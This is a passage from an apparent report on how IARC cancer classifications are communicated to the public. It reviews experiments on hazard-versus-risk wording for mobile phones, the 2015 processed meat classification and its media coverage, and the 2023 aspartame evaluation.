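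The passages about hazard reduced the number of readers who mistook the release for a risk assessment, and the passages about risk assessment did not increase it. But the three groups did not differ in how risky they thought the fields were.

Whether this result is a failure for better wording depends on what the wording is supposed to achieve. If the aim is for people to know what IARC did, the added passages helped. People can learn that IARC has only identified a hazard and still think that phones are dangerous, perhaps because of something they read elsewhere, so perceived risk is a poor measure of whether they understood the release.

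The added passages might also have had an effect that was too small to detect. Suppose they lead 15 readers in 100 to switch from "risk assessment" to "hazard identification", and each of those readers then lowers their rating of the risk by one point on a seven-point scale. The group's average rating falls by only 0.15 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

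Across all three groups, people who believed that IARC had identified a hazard perceived lower risks. Freudenstein and colleagues conclude that it is important for the public to understand the distinction between hazard and risk. But it could equally be that people who aren't worried about phones are more ready to believe that IARC hadn't measured a risk. The experiment changed some people's beliefs about what IARC had done without detectably changing how worried they were, so it gives little support to the idea that understanding the distinction makes people less worried.

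### Narrowing the message

Freudenstein, Boerner and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of generalization descriptions on risk perception*, tested a different kind of clarification. They thought that readers might wrongly apply a warning about phones to every source of electromagnetic fields. They randomly assigned 629 people to read one of three texts, which ARPANSA's *Generalisation increases risk perception for all sources of electromagnetic fields*, a summary by the Australian radiation regulator, describes:

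| Group | Text |
|---|---|
| 1 | An excerpt from IARC's original press release |
| 2 | The same release plus an explanation that the assessment refers only to mobile phones |
| 3 | A rewritten release with "from mobile phones" added at each mention of the fields |

Participants rated the risk from mobile phones and similar devices, phone masts and high-voltage power lines before and after reading. Ratings rose for every source in all three groups, and the groups' ratings did not differ afterwards.

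The increase for phones can be justified, since someone who had never heard that phones might cause cancer has good reason to worry a little more after reading that an expert panel thinks it possible. The increase for power lines is harder to justify, because they produce fields of a much lower frequency, which the release was not about. Two attempts to explain this to readers made no visible difference. However, every group read some version of the release, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from the text and how much from answering the same questions twice.

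People who tended to think that a risk from one source applies to the others gave higher ratings to everything except mobile phones. ARPANSA concludes that believing the warning applies only to phones "reduces risk perception overall". This finding is also a correlation, and the texts designed to encourage that belief did not lower anyone's ratings.

ARPANSA also describes a 2019 Australian experiment in which Zeleke and colleagues gave three groups different amounts of information about their exposure. Perceived risk did not differ between the groups, but people who received measurements of their own exposure, which was far below the legal limit, felt more confident that they could protect themselves. Personal exposure data are a form of risk information, so this slightly supports telling people about doses, though measuring exposure for everyone who owns a phone would be expensive.

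### Admitting doubt

IARC's labels below Group 1 are statements of uncertainty, and being honest about uncertainty may have drawbacks. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification, risk characterization* (Wiedemann, Boerner and Freudenstein, 2021) reports three small experiments with students at German universities. Each student read a short text and rated it on seven-point scales. Half of the texts expressed certainty and half expressed doubt, and half of each kind also gave an explanation that pointed to gaps in knowledge.

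| Students | Topic | Certain version | Uncertain version | Main effect of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 109 | Phones and headaches | Phones can cause headaches | Phones are likely to cause headaches | Less clear, more doubt about the experts |
| 113 | Power lines and childhood leukaemia | 2,400 cases a year worldwide | 100 to 2,400 cases a year | None found |
| 122 | Exposure limits for phones | The limits protect against proven risks | They may not protect against unproven long-term harm | More fear |

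The experiment on headaches is the most relevant to IARC's labels. When the text expressed doubt, the average rating for clarity fell from about 5.9 to 4.7, and doubts about the experts' competence rose from about 4.0 to 4.9. Perceived risk hardly changed, from about 3.8 to 3.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explaining the gaps in knowledge made no detectable difference.

Readers who mistake certainty for severity should have seen the risk as larger after reading the confident text. So should sensible readers, who have reason to worry more about a proven effect than a likely one. The result therefore doesn't fit either kind of reader very well. But with only about 55 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 points or more, so it may have missed a modest effect.

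The wording could also have hidden an effect. At least in English translation, "likely to cause headaches" can mean either that scientists think there is probably a link or that a phone user will probably get a headache. "Can cause headaches" might sound milder. "Probably carcinogenic" is ambiguous in the same way, since it can mean either that scientists are fairly confident of a link or that an exposed person will probably get cancer.

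Wiedemann and colleagues warn against generalizing from well-educated volunteers, or from headaches to brain cancer. They add that their explanations may have led students to blame the experts for not knowing enough. Students might have responded better to an explanation that the question is inherently difficult.

The earlier studies they review give some support from other fields. Fischer and Jungermann found in 1996 that laypeople attached different numbers to words like "rarely" and "frequently" from those the German health agency had officially assigned. Van der Bles and colleagues found in 2020 that expressing uncertainty in words reduced people's trust in a figure, compared with expressing it in numbers or not mentioning it. The leukaemia experiment fits with this, since giving a range of cases did not measurably reduce trust in the experts.

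### What people believe about sweeteners and phones

Surveys of the public avoid the artificial setting of an experiment, but they are harder to connect to anything IARC has written. In April 2024, less than a year after IARC and the World Health Organization issued their joint release on aspartame, Brynskog and colleagues surveyed 1,520 people from a randomly recruited Swedish panel. They asked, "Would you say that the following factors increase the risk of developing cancer?", and people could answer "yes", "no" or "do not know".

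For artificial sweeteners, 45.3% said yes and 24.2% didn't know. Answers did not differ significantly between people with and without a university education. The next table shows some of the answers beside the closest IARC classifications the researchers mention.

| Factor in the survey | Closest IARC classification | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Burnt food | 2A for acrylamide, 1 for benzo[a]pyrene | 50.4% |
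| Artificial sweeteners | 2B for aspartame | 45.3% |
| Sleep deprivation | 2A for night shift work | 30.3% |
| Mobile phone use | 2B for radiofrequency fields | 17.4% |
| Coffee | 3 | 5.5% |

The matches are loose, since aspartame is only one sweetener and people can sleep badly without working nights. But sweeteners and phones relate to the same group, and people were more than twice as likely to say yes to sweeteners as to phones. Most Swedes probably don't consult IARC's list. News coverage and general suspicion of artificial ingredients seem more likely to influence them, though the survey didn't ask where people got their views.

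Older surveys also make it hard to blame IARC for these beliefs. Brynskog and colleagues cite an Australian survey in which 59.8% of respondents thought that mobile phones cause cancer, using data from 2007–2008, three years before IARC classified phone radiation. In a study published in 2020, three years before IARC classified aspartame, 40.2% of Spanish journalism students thought that sweeteners cause cancer.

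The Swedish question cannot separate hazard from risk either. Imagine four people who all answer "yes" about sweeteners:

- One has read that aspartame might be able to cause cancer at some dose.
- One is certain that it can, but only at doses that nobody drinks.
- One thinks that a can a day causes cancer in 1 person in a million.
- One thinks that it causes cancer in 1 person in 10.

The first two are about hazard, with different degrees of confidence, and the last two disagree about the risk by a factor of 100,000. The survey counts all four in the same 45.3%. Someone who correctly remembers that IARC calls aspartame "possibly carcinogenic" has no obvious answer to choose and might reasonably say "do not know". The researchers combined that answer with "no" in their statistical comparisons because they wanted to study people who actively believed in a link.

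A survey of what people have understood would need to ask at least three questions: whether sweeteners can cause cancer at any dose, how sure scientists are, and how many of 1,000 people who drink one can of diet drink a day will get cancer because of it. The researchers' survey also listed smoking and other established causes of cancer, which they acknowledge may have encouraged people to keep saying yes.

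### One agent and one circle of researchers

All four studies by Wiedemann, Freudenstein and their colleagues concern electromagnetic fields. People can't see or taste these fields, nearly everyone owns a phone that emits them, and the public had been arguing about the fields for years before the experiments. Readers with settled opinions may be unusually hard to influence, and experiments about an unfamiliar solvent could produce quite different results.

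The four also share authors, with Peter Wiedemann on all of them and Frederik Freudenstein and Franziska Boerner on three each. From 2011 to 2015 all three researchers worked on the Science Forum EMF, which Wiedemann led and Deutsche Telekom funded, according to *Science Forum Electromagnetic Fields (Science Forum EMF)*, a page from ITAS, the German research institute that hosted the project. The 2012 student survey falls within that period. In the blogger's excerpts, the letter's conflict-of-interest statement names the forum and ITAS but not Deutsche Telekom. Freudenstein and Wiedemann also wrote *Exposure knowledge and risk perception of RF EMF* (2015) with Nadège Varsier, who worked for another phone company, Orange.

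The later funding is less clear. The University of Wollongong's online repository lists the International Arctic Research Center in Alaska as the funder of the 2023 study, probably by mistake, because the centre has the same initials as the cancer agency. Wiedemann has also worked for public bodies, including Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, which published his team's *Evaluation of Communication on the Differences between "Risk" and "Hazard"* (2010).

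A phone company would benefit from research showing that people overestimate the risk from phones and that IARC is to blame. The 2014 letter comes close to that conclusion, so its funding deserves some weight. Funding matters less for the experiments on wording, because they found that careful explanations don't reassure people, and a company that wanted to reassure its customers would be unlikely to want that result.

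Evidence on professionals is scarcer. In the Spanish survey, 48.2% of the students thought that phones cause cancer, which suggests that future journalists share the public's beliefs, but the survey didn't test whether they could interpret a classification. Among general practitioners, those who gave more wrong answers to factual questions about electromagnetic fields were more concerned about the fields, while the number of right answers made no difference. Scientists may need help as well. *The hazards of hazard identification in environmental epidemiology*, an epidemiologist's commentary, reports that researchers from different disciplines often find the distinction between hazard and risk far from obvious.

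None of these studies directly tests Sandman's claim that readers mistake certainty about a hazard for the size of the risk. Researchers could test it by describing a fictional chemical to readers and independently varying whether IARC puts it in Group 1 or Group 2B and whether it would cause 1 extra cancer in 100 people or 1 in 100,000. They would then ask readers how sure scientists are that the chemical causes cancer and how many people would get cancer from it. If readers expected more cancers from the Group 1 version when the stated risk was the same, the label would be misleading them. Another set of readers could see a potency category like the one Doe and colleagues propose, because nobody has shown that people would understand "Category A" any better than IARC's groups.

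### Which remedies look worthwhile

IARC should explain the distinction between hazard and risk in the release itself, which would take a sentence or two. In the 2020 experiment, this explanation corrected some readers' beliefs about what IARC had done, but IARC should not expect it to calm people down.

Giving absolute risks looks more promising, since so many students misread a 40% increase as 4 in 10. But the survey doesn't show that they would understand an absolute figure. Absolute figures are also easier to give for Group 1 agents than for Group 2B. A release on phones could have mentioned the 1.9 extra gliomas per 100,000 heavy users a year, but it would also have had to warn that the true number might be zero. Readers would have had to understand both a small risk and doubt about whether phones cause glioma at all.

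When the evidence on an agent is doubtful, Sandman's last option, leaving out the size of the risk, may be the better one. In 2011 IARC instead said it had not quantified the risk, then quoted the 40% figure. If IARC gave no figure, reporters would probably look for one elsewhere, so IARC would need someone ready to put it in context.

There is little evidence so far that longer explanations of uncertainty help readers. In the experiment on exposure limits, an added explanation lowered the text's rating for understandability from about 6.1 to 5.2. IARC can't drop words like "possibly" to appear more competent, because those words express its finding. Before it next revises its Preamble, it could test other words or a short scale showing where the evidence stands. Testing these on a few thousand readers, with agents other than phones, would cost far less than the value of a single Monograph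 meeting to the people who rely on it.

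## The 2015 classification of processed meat

When IARC announced in October 2015 that processed meat causes cancer, it also reported that every 50 grams eaten daily raises the risk of bowel cancer by 18%. Kurt Straif, the head of its Monographs programme, said in the press release that the risk to an individual is small. Some newspapers still told readers that bacon was as dangerous as cigarettes.

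IARC could give a figure for the risk because researchers had studied people who ate ordinary amounts of processed meat, so it did not have to extrapolate from studies of rats or factory workers. But the figure was a relative risk, which few readers can compare with the risk of smoking.

### What the Working Group decided

A Working Group of 22 scientists from ten countries met in Lyon and considered more than 800 studies of cancer in people. *Carcinogenicity of consumption of red and processed meat* (Bouvard, Loomis and colleagues, 2015), which summarized the meeting for IARC, reports that the group put processed meat in Group 1 and red meat in Group 2A. Red meat means unprocessed meat from mammals, such as beef, pork and lamb. Processed meat is meat salted, cured, fermented or smoked to add flavour or preserve it, and it can include poultry.

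Most of the evidence concerns bowel cancer. It comes from cohort studies, which ask people what they eat and then follow them for years, and from case-control studies, which ask people with and without cancer what they used to eat.

| | Processed meat | Red meat |
|---|---|---|
| Group | 1 | 2A |
| Evidence in humans | Sufficient | Limited |
| Evidence in animals | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Evidence on mechanism | Moderate | Strong |
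| Cohort studies that found more bowel cancer | 12 of 18 | 7 of 14 |
| Informative case-control studies that did | 6 of 9 | 7 of 15 |
| Increase in bowel cancer risk | 18% per 50 g a day | 17% per 100 g a day |
| 95% confidence interval | 10% to 28% | 5% to 31% |

The percentages come from a meta-analysis of ten cohort studies. Gram for gram, processed meat looks about twice as harmful as red meat, but it is in a higher group because the evidence that it causes cancer is stronger. The results for processed meat were more consistent across populations. Several of the best studies of red meat found no clear association with bowel cancer, and the Working Group couldn't rule out that people who eat a lot of it differ in other ways.

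The evidence on mechanism was better for red meat than for processed meat. In two experiments, volunteers who ate 300 or 420 grams of red meat a day had more of one kind of DNA damage in cells from the bowel. The damage probably came from N-nitroso compounds, which form in the gut with the help of haem, the iron-containing pigment that makes meat red. IARC's full volume, *Red Meat and Processed Meat* (2018), notes that researchers had done few such experiments with processed meat. Processed meat was still placed in Group 1 because sufficient evidence in humans is enough for that classification.

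Red meat's 2A classification depended on the evidence on mechanism, and some scientists dispute part of that evidence. Kruger and Zhou concluded in 2018 that studies don't provide enough evidence that haem causes bowel cancer, according to Zec, Minto and colleagues (2019) in *Communicating Risk Regarding Food Consumption*. But haem was only one of several substances the Working Group considered. If all the evidence on mechanism were rejected, red meat would belong in 2B under the current table.

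The decision on processed meat wasn't unanimous either. Bouvard and colleagues write that "a majority" of the Working Group found the human evidence sufficient. The members who disagreed may have understood the difference between hazard and risk and still doubted that the hazard had been established.

### From 18% to one person in 100

To turn the 18% into a number of people, a reader needs to know how common bowel cancer is. The statistician David Spiegelhalter did the calculation for Britain the day after the announcement, and Full Fact's *Processed meat isn't as big a cause of cancer as smoking* (2015) quotes it:

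1. About 6 in 100 people get bowel cancer at some point in their lives.
2. If all 100 ate an extra 50 grams of bacon a day, roughly three rashers, the number would rise by 18%, and 6 × 1.18 is about 7.
3. So there would be one extra case among 100 people who ate bacon every day of their lives.

Across the confidence interval, the total ranges from 6.6 to 7.7 cases, which is 0.6 to 1.7 more than the starting figure of 6. That starting figure includes people who eat bacon, so the risk for people who never do is probably a little lower, but the difference between the two groups is still about one case in 100.

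The number of extra cases also depends on the country and the period. In the United States, where the American Cancer Society puts the lifetime risk at about 4 in 100, the same increase means about 0.7 extra cases per 100 people. The effect looks much smaller over ten years. A 50-year-old man has a 0.68% chance of getting bowel cancer in the next decade, according to the Irish Farmers Journal, and an 18% relative increase raises it to 0.80%, or about one extra case per 800 men.

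In most countries with data, people who eat processed meat average 50 to 100 grams a day, and high consumers eat more than 200. If each extra 50 grams multiplied the risk by 1.18, an extra 200 grams would nearly double it, from 6 in 100 to between 11 and 12. The increase may level off before that point, but while it is fair to call the risk from one portion a day "small", the word is less clearly right for four.

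The 50 grams is the unit that the meta-analysis used, not a safe limit. WHO's *Cancer* (2015), a page of questions and answers about the decision, explains that the data could not show whether a safe level exists. Even Zec and colleagues, in an article about how badly the public understood the announcement, mistake the figure for a limit when they write that the WHO considers more than 50 grams a day a hazard.

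### How much worse smoking is

Everyone who compares the two agrees that smoking is far worse, but the size of the gap depends on the measure.

| Measure | Smoking | Processed meat | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in relative risk | About 1,900% (lung cancer) | 18% (bowel cancer, 50 g a day) | About 100 |
| Extra cases per 100 lifelong users | More than 19 (lung cancer, a pack a day) | About 1 (bowel cancer, 50 g a day) | About 19 |
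| Cancer deaths a year worldwide | About 1 million | About 34,000 | About 29 |

The first row uses a roughly twentyfold risk of lung cancer in smokers, from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic*. The second uses statistician Kevin McConway's estimate, quoted by Full Fact, that about 1 in 100 lifelong non-smokers in Britain gets lung cancer, compared with more than 20 in 100 people who smoke a pack a day.

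The ratio falls from 100 to 19 between those rows because bowel cancer is much more common than lung cancer in people who don't smoke. The second row still understates the cancer risk from smoking, since it counts only lung cancer and tobacco causes several other kinds.

The death estimates come from the Global Burden of Disease Project, which estimates the illness and death due to various causes. WHO's page also gives the project's estimates of cancer deaths from alcohol (600,000 a year), air pollution (more than 200,000) and red meat (50,000, if red meat does cause cancer). These totals depend on how many people smoke or eat meat, so they don't show how much a smoker would gain by quitting. They are more useful to a health minister deciding how to spend a fixed budget.

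Even IARC's own staff could get the comparison wrong. Dana Loomis, one of the IARC scientists who summarized the decision, correctly explained that the groups rank evidence, but then said that the risk from smoking was "ten times larger" (Hackwill, *IARC risks confusion with report on cancer-causing meats*). None of the three measures gives a factor of ten.

### What the newspapers reported

The misreading began on 22 October, four days before the announcement, when the Daily Mail reported that global health chiefs were about to rule that processed meat was as big a threat as cigarettes. IARC's press release could not have prevented that story. On the day of the announcement, reporters had the release and WHO's page of questions and answers, and some used them better than others.

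| Outlet | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Mail | 22 October | "as big a cancer threat as cigarettes" |
| The Telegraph | 26 October | "ranks alongside smoking as major cause of cancer" |
| The Guardian | 26 October | "among most carcinogenic substances" |
| Scientific American | 26 October | "Pose Same Cancer Risk as Smoking, Asbestos" |
| BBC News | 26 October | "A bacon sandwich is not as bad as smoking" |

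The Daily Mail and Scientific American were wrong, and The Guardian treated a grade for the strength of evidence as a ranking of potency. The Telegraph's "ranks alongside" is true of the group but suggests that the two cause similar amounts of cancer. Sandman found no story that got the key facts flatly wrong, so he must have missed some.

Scientific American published an accurate article under a mistaken headline. In *Processed Meats Pose Same Cancer Risk as Smoking, Asbestos*, a Reuters report, Trompiz (2015) quoted Straif as saying that the individual risk "remains small". The magazine added a note the same day saying that it had changed the headline, but the version on its website still contains the mistake.

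Country Guide carried another Reuters report from that day, *Processed meat can cause cancer, red meat probably can*, which included the figures of 34,000 deaths from processed meat and one million from tobacco. Readers could tell from these figures that the headline about equal risk was false, but people who saw only that headline didn't have them.

Campaigners on both sides also had reasons to make the classification sound more extreme than it was. Meat Free Monday's *Processed meat 'as carcinogenic as cigarettes', says WHO* (2015) described sausages as "just as hazardous to the health as smoking". The North American Meat Institute, a trade association that had sent an observer to the meeting, accused IARC of having "tortured the data", according to Medical Xpress (2015). It also complained that the Working Group hadn't considered the nutritional benefits of meat. That is true and matters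 for dietary advice, but these benefits have no bearing on whether processed meat can cause cancer.

WHO had addressed the main misunderstanding on its page on the first day, explaining that sharing a group with tobacco and asbestos does "NOT" (capitals in the original) mean being equally dangerous. Three days later, after what it called a number of queries and expressions of concern, WHO issued a statement that the report did not ask people to stop eating processed meat. This statement addressed only what people should do. Someone could accept that WHO wasn't telling them to give up bacon and still think that bacon was as bad as smoking.

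The WHO spokesman Gregory Hartl said that people had "misinterpreted" the message, according to The Irish Times' *WHO: Processed meat cancer report message 'misinterpreted'*. He also conceded that it was a "shortcoming" of the classification system that tobacco, processed meat and arsenic were in the same group. His reason for not comparing tobacco with meat was that no level of tobacco is safe, but WHO's page had left open whether any level of processed meat is safe.

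On 27 October, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact rated the claim that processed meat is as big a cancer threat as cigarettes "Inaccurate". The claim resurfaced in July 2018, when a website called Truth Reporter announced that WHO had "officially" declared bacon as harmful as cigarettes. People shared the article more than 580,000 times. Science Feedback's *Claim that the World Health Organization finds "bacon as harmful as cigarettes"* (2018) also rated it "Inaccurate".

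Full Fact corrected the size of the risk but overstated the certainty, writing that scientists consider it "beyond doubt" that processed meat increases the risk of cancer. "Sufficient" evidence is a lower standard, and some members of the Working Group didn't think processed meat had met it.

The error would have been harder to make if IARC had said near the top of the release that a daily portion of processed meat causes about one extra case of bowel cancer per 100 people, and that smoking a pack of cigarettes a day causes about 20 times as many cases of lung cancer. Experiments on announcements about mobile phones give little reason to expect that this would have calmed everyone, but headline writers would at least have had a comparison of risks to use instead of the group number that processed meat shares with tobacco.

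### Whether people ate less

Zec and colleagues, who were interested in the harm that alarming announcements can do, found no data from which to predict how much revenue the meat industry would lose, so they simulated the consequences for ten European countries.

If 1% of the people who ate more than 40 grams of processed meat a day cut down, the model gave about 406 fewer cases of bowel cancer a year. The interval ran from 244 more cases to 1,057 fewer, so the estimate is compatible with no benefit. If 15% cut down, the model gave about 2,087 fewer cases a year. The researchers also assumed that between 0.1% and 1% of workers in the processed meat industry would lose their jobs, and estimated that this would cause between 27 and 272 deaths over four years.

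These numbers show only that job losses can kill people too. The researchers took the job losses from unrelated cases, including a Chinese tobacco tax and the Canadian outbreak of mad cow disease, and nothing links a given fall in bacon eating to a given number of redundancies. They also compared annual cancer cases with deaths over four years, although many people survive bowel cancer.

Food scares can change what people buy. Zec and colleagues report that British beef consumption fell by 17% in 1996, after an announcement linked mad cow disease to a fatal brain disease in people. But even an equally sharp fall in bacon sales in November 2015 would not have shown that shoppers misunderstood IARC. A person who knew that a daily portion adds one case per 100 people might sensibly decide to eat less. Another might believe that bacon is as bad as cigarettes and keep buying it, as many smokers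 keep buying cigarettes. To learn why shoppers made their choices, researchers would have to ask them what they believed.

### A real disagreement about certainty

Four years later, another panel, from a consortium of dietary guideline researchers called NutriRECS, reviewed much of the same research. *Unprocessed Red Meat and Processed Meat Consumption* (Johnston, Zeraatkar and colleagues, 2019) advised most adults to continue eating as much processed meat as before. Eleven of the 14 panel members voted for this advice, which the panel called a weak recommendation based on low-certainty evidence.

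NutriRECS knew that any risk was small and also doubted that it was real, so its position did not come from confusing hazard with risk. Its panel used GRADE, a system that medical guideline writers use to rate evidence. Under GRADE, randomized trials start at high certainty and observational studies start at low, because people who choose to eat differently may also differ in other ways. Observational studies can receive a higher rating, for instance if they find a very large effect.

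A hidden difference between groups can more easily explain a small increase in risk than a large one. Suppose some habit raises the risk of bowel cancer by half, and 60% of people who eat a lot of processed meat have the habit, compared with 20% of everyone else. The habit raises the average risk by 30% in the first group and 10% in the second. People who eat a lot of processed meat would then get 18% more bowel cancer (1.30 ÷ 1.10) even if the meat were harmless. To explain smokers' twentyfold risk of lung cancer, a hidden habit would have to be at least 20 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and it is hard to think of one.

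The studies of meat did adjust for obvious possible confounders, such as smoking, drinking and body weight, but sceptics worry about factors that researchers missed or measured badly. IARC names confounding and the measurement of people's diets as the two main challenges its Working Group faced. It responds that the association with processed meat appeared in large studies in Europe, Japan and the United States. The habits that go with eating processed meat probably differ between those places, so a single overlooked habit is less likely to explain all the results. IARC also counts laboratory evidence on how meat might cause cancer, which GRADE does not treat as a separate body of evidence.

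Critics of NutriRECS, including nutrition researchers at Harvard, objected that GRADE was designed mainly for drug trials. Nobody can randomly assign thousands of people to eat bacon or avoid it for 30 years, so in their view the panel was downgrading the research for lacking trials that can't be done. The panel's defenders can reply that evidence doesn't become stronger because better evidence is impossible to get. That is a fair reply, but many readers will take "low certainty" to mean that there is probably no effect, when in GRADE it means that the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate.

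The two bodies also asked different questions. IARC asked whether processed meat can cause cancer, while NutriRECS asked whether people should eat less of it, taking into account that many people enjoy meat and don't want to give it up. The NutriRECS panel considered a reduction of three servings a week, or about 21 grams a day. By IARC's figure, that would lower the risk of bowel cancer by about 7%, which would prevent around 4 cases among 1,000 people in Britain over their lifetimes. Someone could accept IARC's conclusion in full and still decide that this benefit wasn't worth giving up three bacon sandwiches a week. Even a person who shared NutriRECS's doubts could choose to give up the sandwiches because it is a small sacrifice.

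In a "Burden of Proof" study in *Nature Medicine*, Haile and colleagues (2025) estimated that eating up to about 55 grams of processed meat a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by at least 7% on average, compared with eating none. This figure is deliberately cautious to allow for disagreement between studies. It isn't directly comparable with IARC's 18%, which is a central estimate for a full 50 grams a day. They gave the association two stars out of five, meaning that it is weak or that the studies are inconsistent, but still thought it sensible to advise people to limit processed meat.

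An earlier study that used the same method gave smoking and lung cancer five stars. The stars combine the size of an effect with the strength of the evidence, so they can't replace IARC's groups as a measure of the evidence alone. But they can show differences between agents in Group 1, which is the highest group and includes any agent with sufficient evidence in humans. Processed meat, which a divided panel judged to have met that standard, has the same label as tobacco, which met it long ago and by a wide margin.

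## The 2023 classification of aspartame

On 14 July 2023 two expert committees announced their findings on aspartame, the sweetener in many diet drinks, in a single press release. IARC had placed aspartame in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic to humans". The other committee had assessed the risk and kept the existing limit on daily intake. An adult would have to drink more than nine cans of diet drink a day to exceed that limit.

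If publishing a risk assessment with a classification prevents confusion, it should have done so here, because the release clearly explained the difference between hazard and risk. But the two committees also disagreed about how good the evidence was that aspartame causes cancer, and the release called their reviews "complementary" without explaining the disagreement.

### Two meetings and a leak

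Before 2023, IARC had never reviewed aspartame, although food companies had used it widely since the 1980s. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which the World Health Organization runs with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, had already reviewed it twice and had set the limit on daily intake in 1981.

The US health department didn't want IARC to review aspartame. Food & Beverage Insider's *Experts come out in defense of aspartame* reports that a department official argued an IARC review would be incomplete and could confuse consumers, because IARC can use only public data while JECFA also sees companies' confidential studies. This difference in data was smaller than usual for aspartame, because the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had put company studies on its website after a call for data in 2011, where IARC could read them.

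IARC's Working Group met in Lyon from 6 to 13 June 2023, and JECFA met from 27 June to 6 July. IARC's *Aspartame, Methyleugenol, and Isoeugenol* (2024), which gives the full reasons for the classification, reports that the two programmes shared search results and that staff from each attended the other's meeting. Three of the seven observers at IARC's meeting then sat on JECFA as members. The committees are therefore unlikely to have disagreed because one didn't know what the other had read.

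IARC's result was meant to stay confidential until 14 July, but it leaked, apparently while JECFA was still at work. Ingredients Network's *Manufacturers await groundbreaking aspartame news* quotes Frances Hunt-Wood, head of a sweetener trade association, as saying nobody could draw conclusions until both reports were out. A soft-drink trade body later complained that the "leaked opinion" had confused consumers. For a week or more, the public had news of a possible hazard but no new assessment of the risk, which the joint release was supposed to prevent.

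### Why IARC chose Group 2B

The Working Group graded all three kinds of evidence as limited. Limited evidence in humans is enough by itself for Group 2B, so the classification depended on a few studies of liver cancer.

None of these studies measured aspartame itself. They asked people how many artificially sweetened drinks they had, and the Working Group accepted the drinks as a stand-in for aspartame in places and periods where most of them contained it. There were three such studies of liver cancer, covering four cohorts:

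| Study | Who | Comparison | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC (Europe) | All participants | Each extra 330 ml serving a week | 1.06 (1.03–1.09) |
| NIH-AARP and PLCO (US), first 12 years | People with diabetes at the start | Each extra drink a day | 1.13 (1.02–1.25) |
| The same | People without diabetes | Each extra drink a day | No association |
| CPS-II (US) | All participants | Drinkers and non-drinkers | No association |
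| CPS-II | Men who had never smoked | Two or more a day, against none | 1.44 (0.99–2.08) |

A hazard ratio of 1.06 means the rate of liver cancer was 6% higher. IARC concluded that the studies were consistent with each other and gave credible evidence of an association, but that bias might still explain it.

The findings are not very consistent. Only EPIC, with 151 cases, found an association across all its participants. The other two studies found one only in subgroups, and researchers who look at enough subgroups will find some associations by chance. In the pooled American study, the association also disappeared after the first 12 years. The sizes of the associations don't match well either. If each weekly serving multiplied the rate by 1.06, a daily serving would raise it by about 50%, compared with 13% in the American study.

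Confounding is a particular problem with diet drinks, because people who are overweight or have diabetes often choose them, and both conditions are linked to liver cancer. In CPS-II, adjusting for body weight lowered the hazard ratio among men who had never smoked from 1.44 to 1.21. IARC diagrammed the likely causes of liver cancer to decide which ones a study had to adjust for, and concluded that adjusting for weight would also remove much of the confounding from smoking, alcohol and hepatitis.

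All three studies accounted for diabetes at the start, but none adjusted for diabetes that developed later. A 2023 French analysis linked aspartame to diabetes, and if aspartame causes liver cancer by causing diabetes, adjusting for later diabetes would hide part of the effect. But people who are becoming diabetic may also switch to diet drinks. Without the adjustment, the drinks would then appear to cause liver cancers that diabetes had caused.

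Crude measurement of intake is one argument for IARC's reading. When a study's errors in measuring intake are unrelated to who later gets cancer, they tend to make a real association look smaller. The true effect could therefore be larger than these figures suggest.

### The studies that counted for less

The French NutriNet-Santé cohort had much better data on intake. Its researchers repeatedly asked people for detailed records of what they ate and drank, including brands, and calculated their aspartame intake from all sources. Women with higher intakes had 22% more breast cancer than women who consumed none, but there was no increase in the other five cohorts with data on breast cancer. The NutriNet-Santé researchers didn't report separate results for liver cancer, the cancer on which IARC based its classification.

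The results for blood cancers were also inconsistent. In two American cohorts, men who drank diet soda daily had about twice the rate of multiple myeloma, but women had no increase. Two other large cohorts showed no association. The Working Group graded the evidence as inadequate for every cancer except liver cancer.

Drewnowski and Fulgoni (2025), in *Should Atypical and Non-Representative Studies Such as NutriNet Santé Be Used*, object that the French volunteers were unusual. They were mostly thin, educated women, and those who used more sweeteners also smoked more. Their aspartame intakes were also very low, averaging 47 mg a day even among the higher consumers. Drewnowski and Fulgoni think such a narrow range makes the results unreliable. This is a reasonable criticism of the breast cancer finding, but it does not affect the case for Group 2B, which rests on other cohorts.

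The main evidence from animals came from the Ramazzini Institute in Italy, whose researchers reported more tumours in mice and rats of both sexes. The Working Group graded this evidence as limited because it had doubts about the design and some of the diagnoses. Without those doubts, tumours in two species would have been sufficient evidence. In two of the studies, the mothers received aspartame during pregnancy, and the researchers analysed the pups without allowing for which litter they came from. If five pups in one litter inherited a tendency to develop tumours, the analysis would treat them as five separate pieces of evidence about aspartame, although their tumours had a single cause.

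A minority of the Working Group thought the animal evidence was sufficient, which would have put aspartame in Group 2A. The evidence on mechanism was also limited. Aspartame caused oxidative stress in rodents, and there were some signs of inflammation, but many of the studies reporting DNA damage had flaws.

Leprêtre (2023), in an article on a law firm's website, notes that the Working Group included a scientist from the Ramazzini Institute and a co-author of the EPIC study. IARC's rules do not let members lead the assessment of their own work, and most of the group did not accept the Ramazzini results as sufficient. The EPIC connection is more awkward because that study was the strongest part of the case.

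Mary Schubauer-Berigan of IARC's Monographs programme told reporters that the classification was not a statement of "a known cancer hazard" and was more of a call for research, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *WHO warns of sweetener that may cause cancer FDA disagrees*. This describes Group 2B accurately, but it is hard to infer from a label that contains the word "carcinogenic".

### How JECFA reached its result

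JECFA concluded that no aspartame reaches the bloodstream intact, because enzymes in the gut split it completely into phenylalanine, aspartic acid and methanol. Ordinary foods release the same three substances in larger amounts, according to Leprêtre's summary of the committee's findings. If aspartame did cause liver cancer, it would have to do so through one of these substances or indirectly, perhaps by changing how the body responds to insulin.

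IARC describes the same process, though it also cites a 1998 study in which rodents absorbed 10–12% of a dose intact. IARC looked closely at the methanol, which makes up about a tenth of aspartame by weight, because the liver turns methanol into formaldehyde, a Group 1 agent. But even someone who consumed the full daily limit of aspartame would get only 1–10% of their methanol from it, while the body makes more than 80% itself. The formaldehyde breaks down within minutes. IARC had no evidence on whether aspartame adds significantly to the formaldehyde normally in the body.

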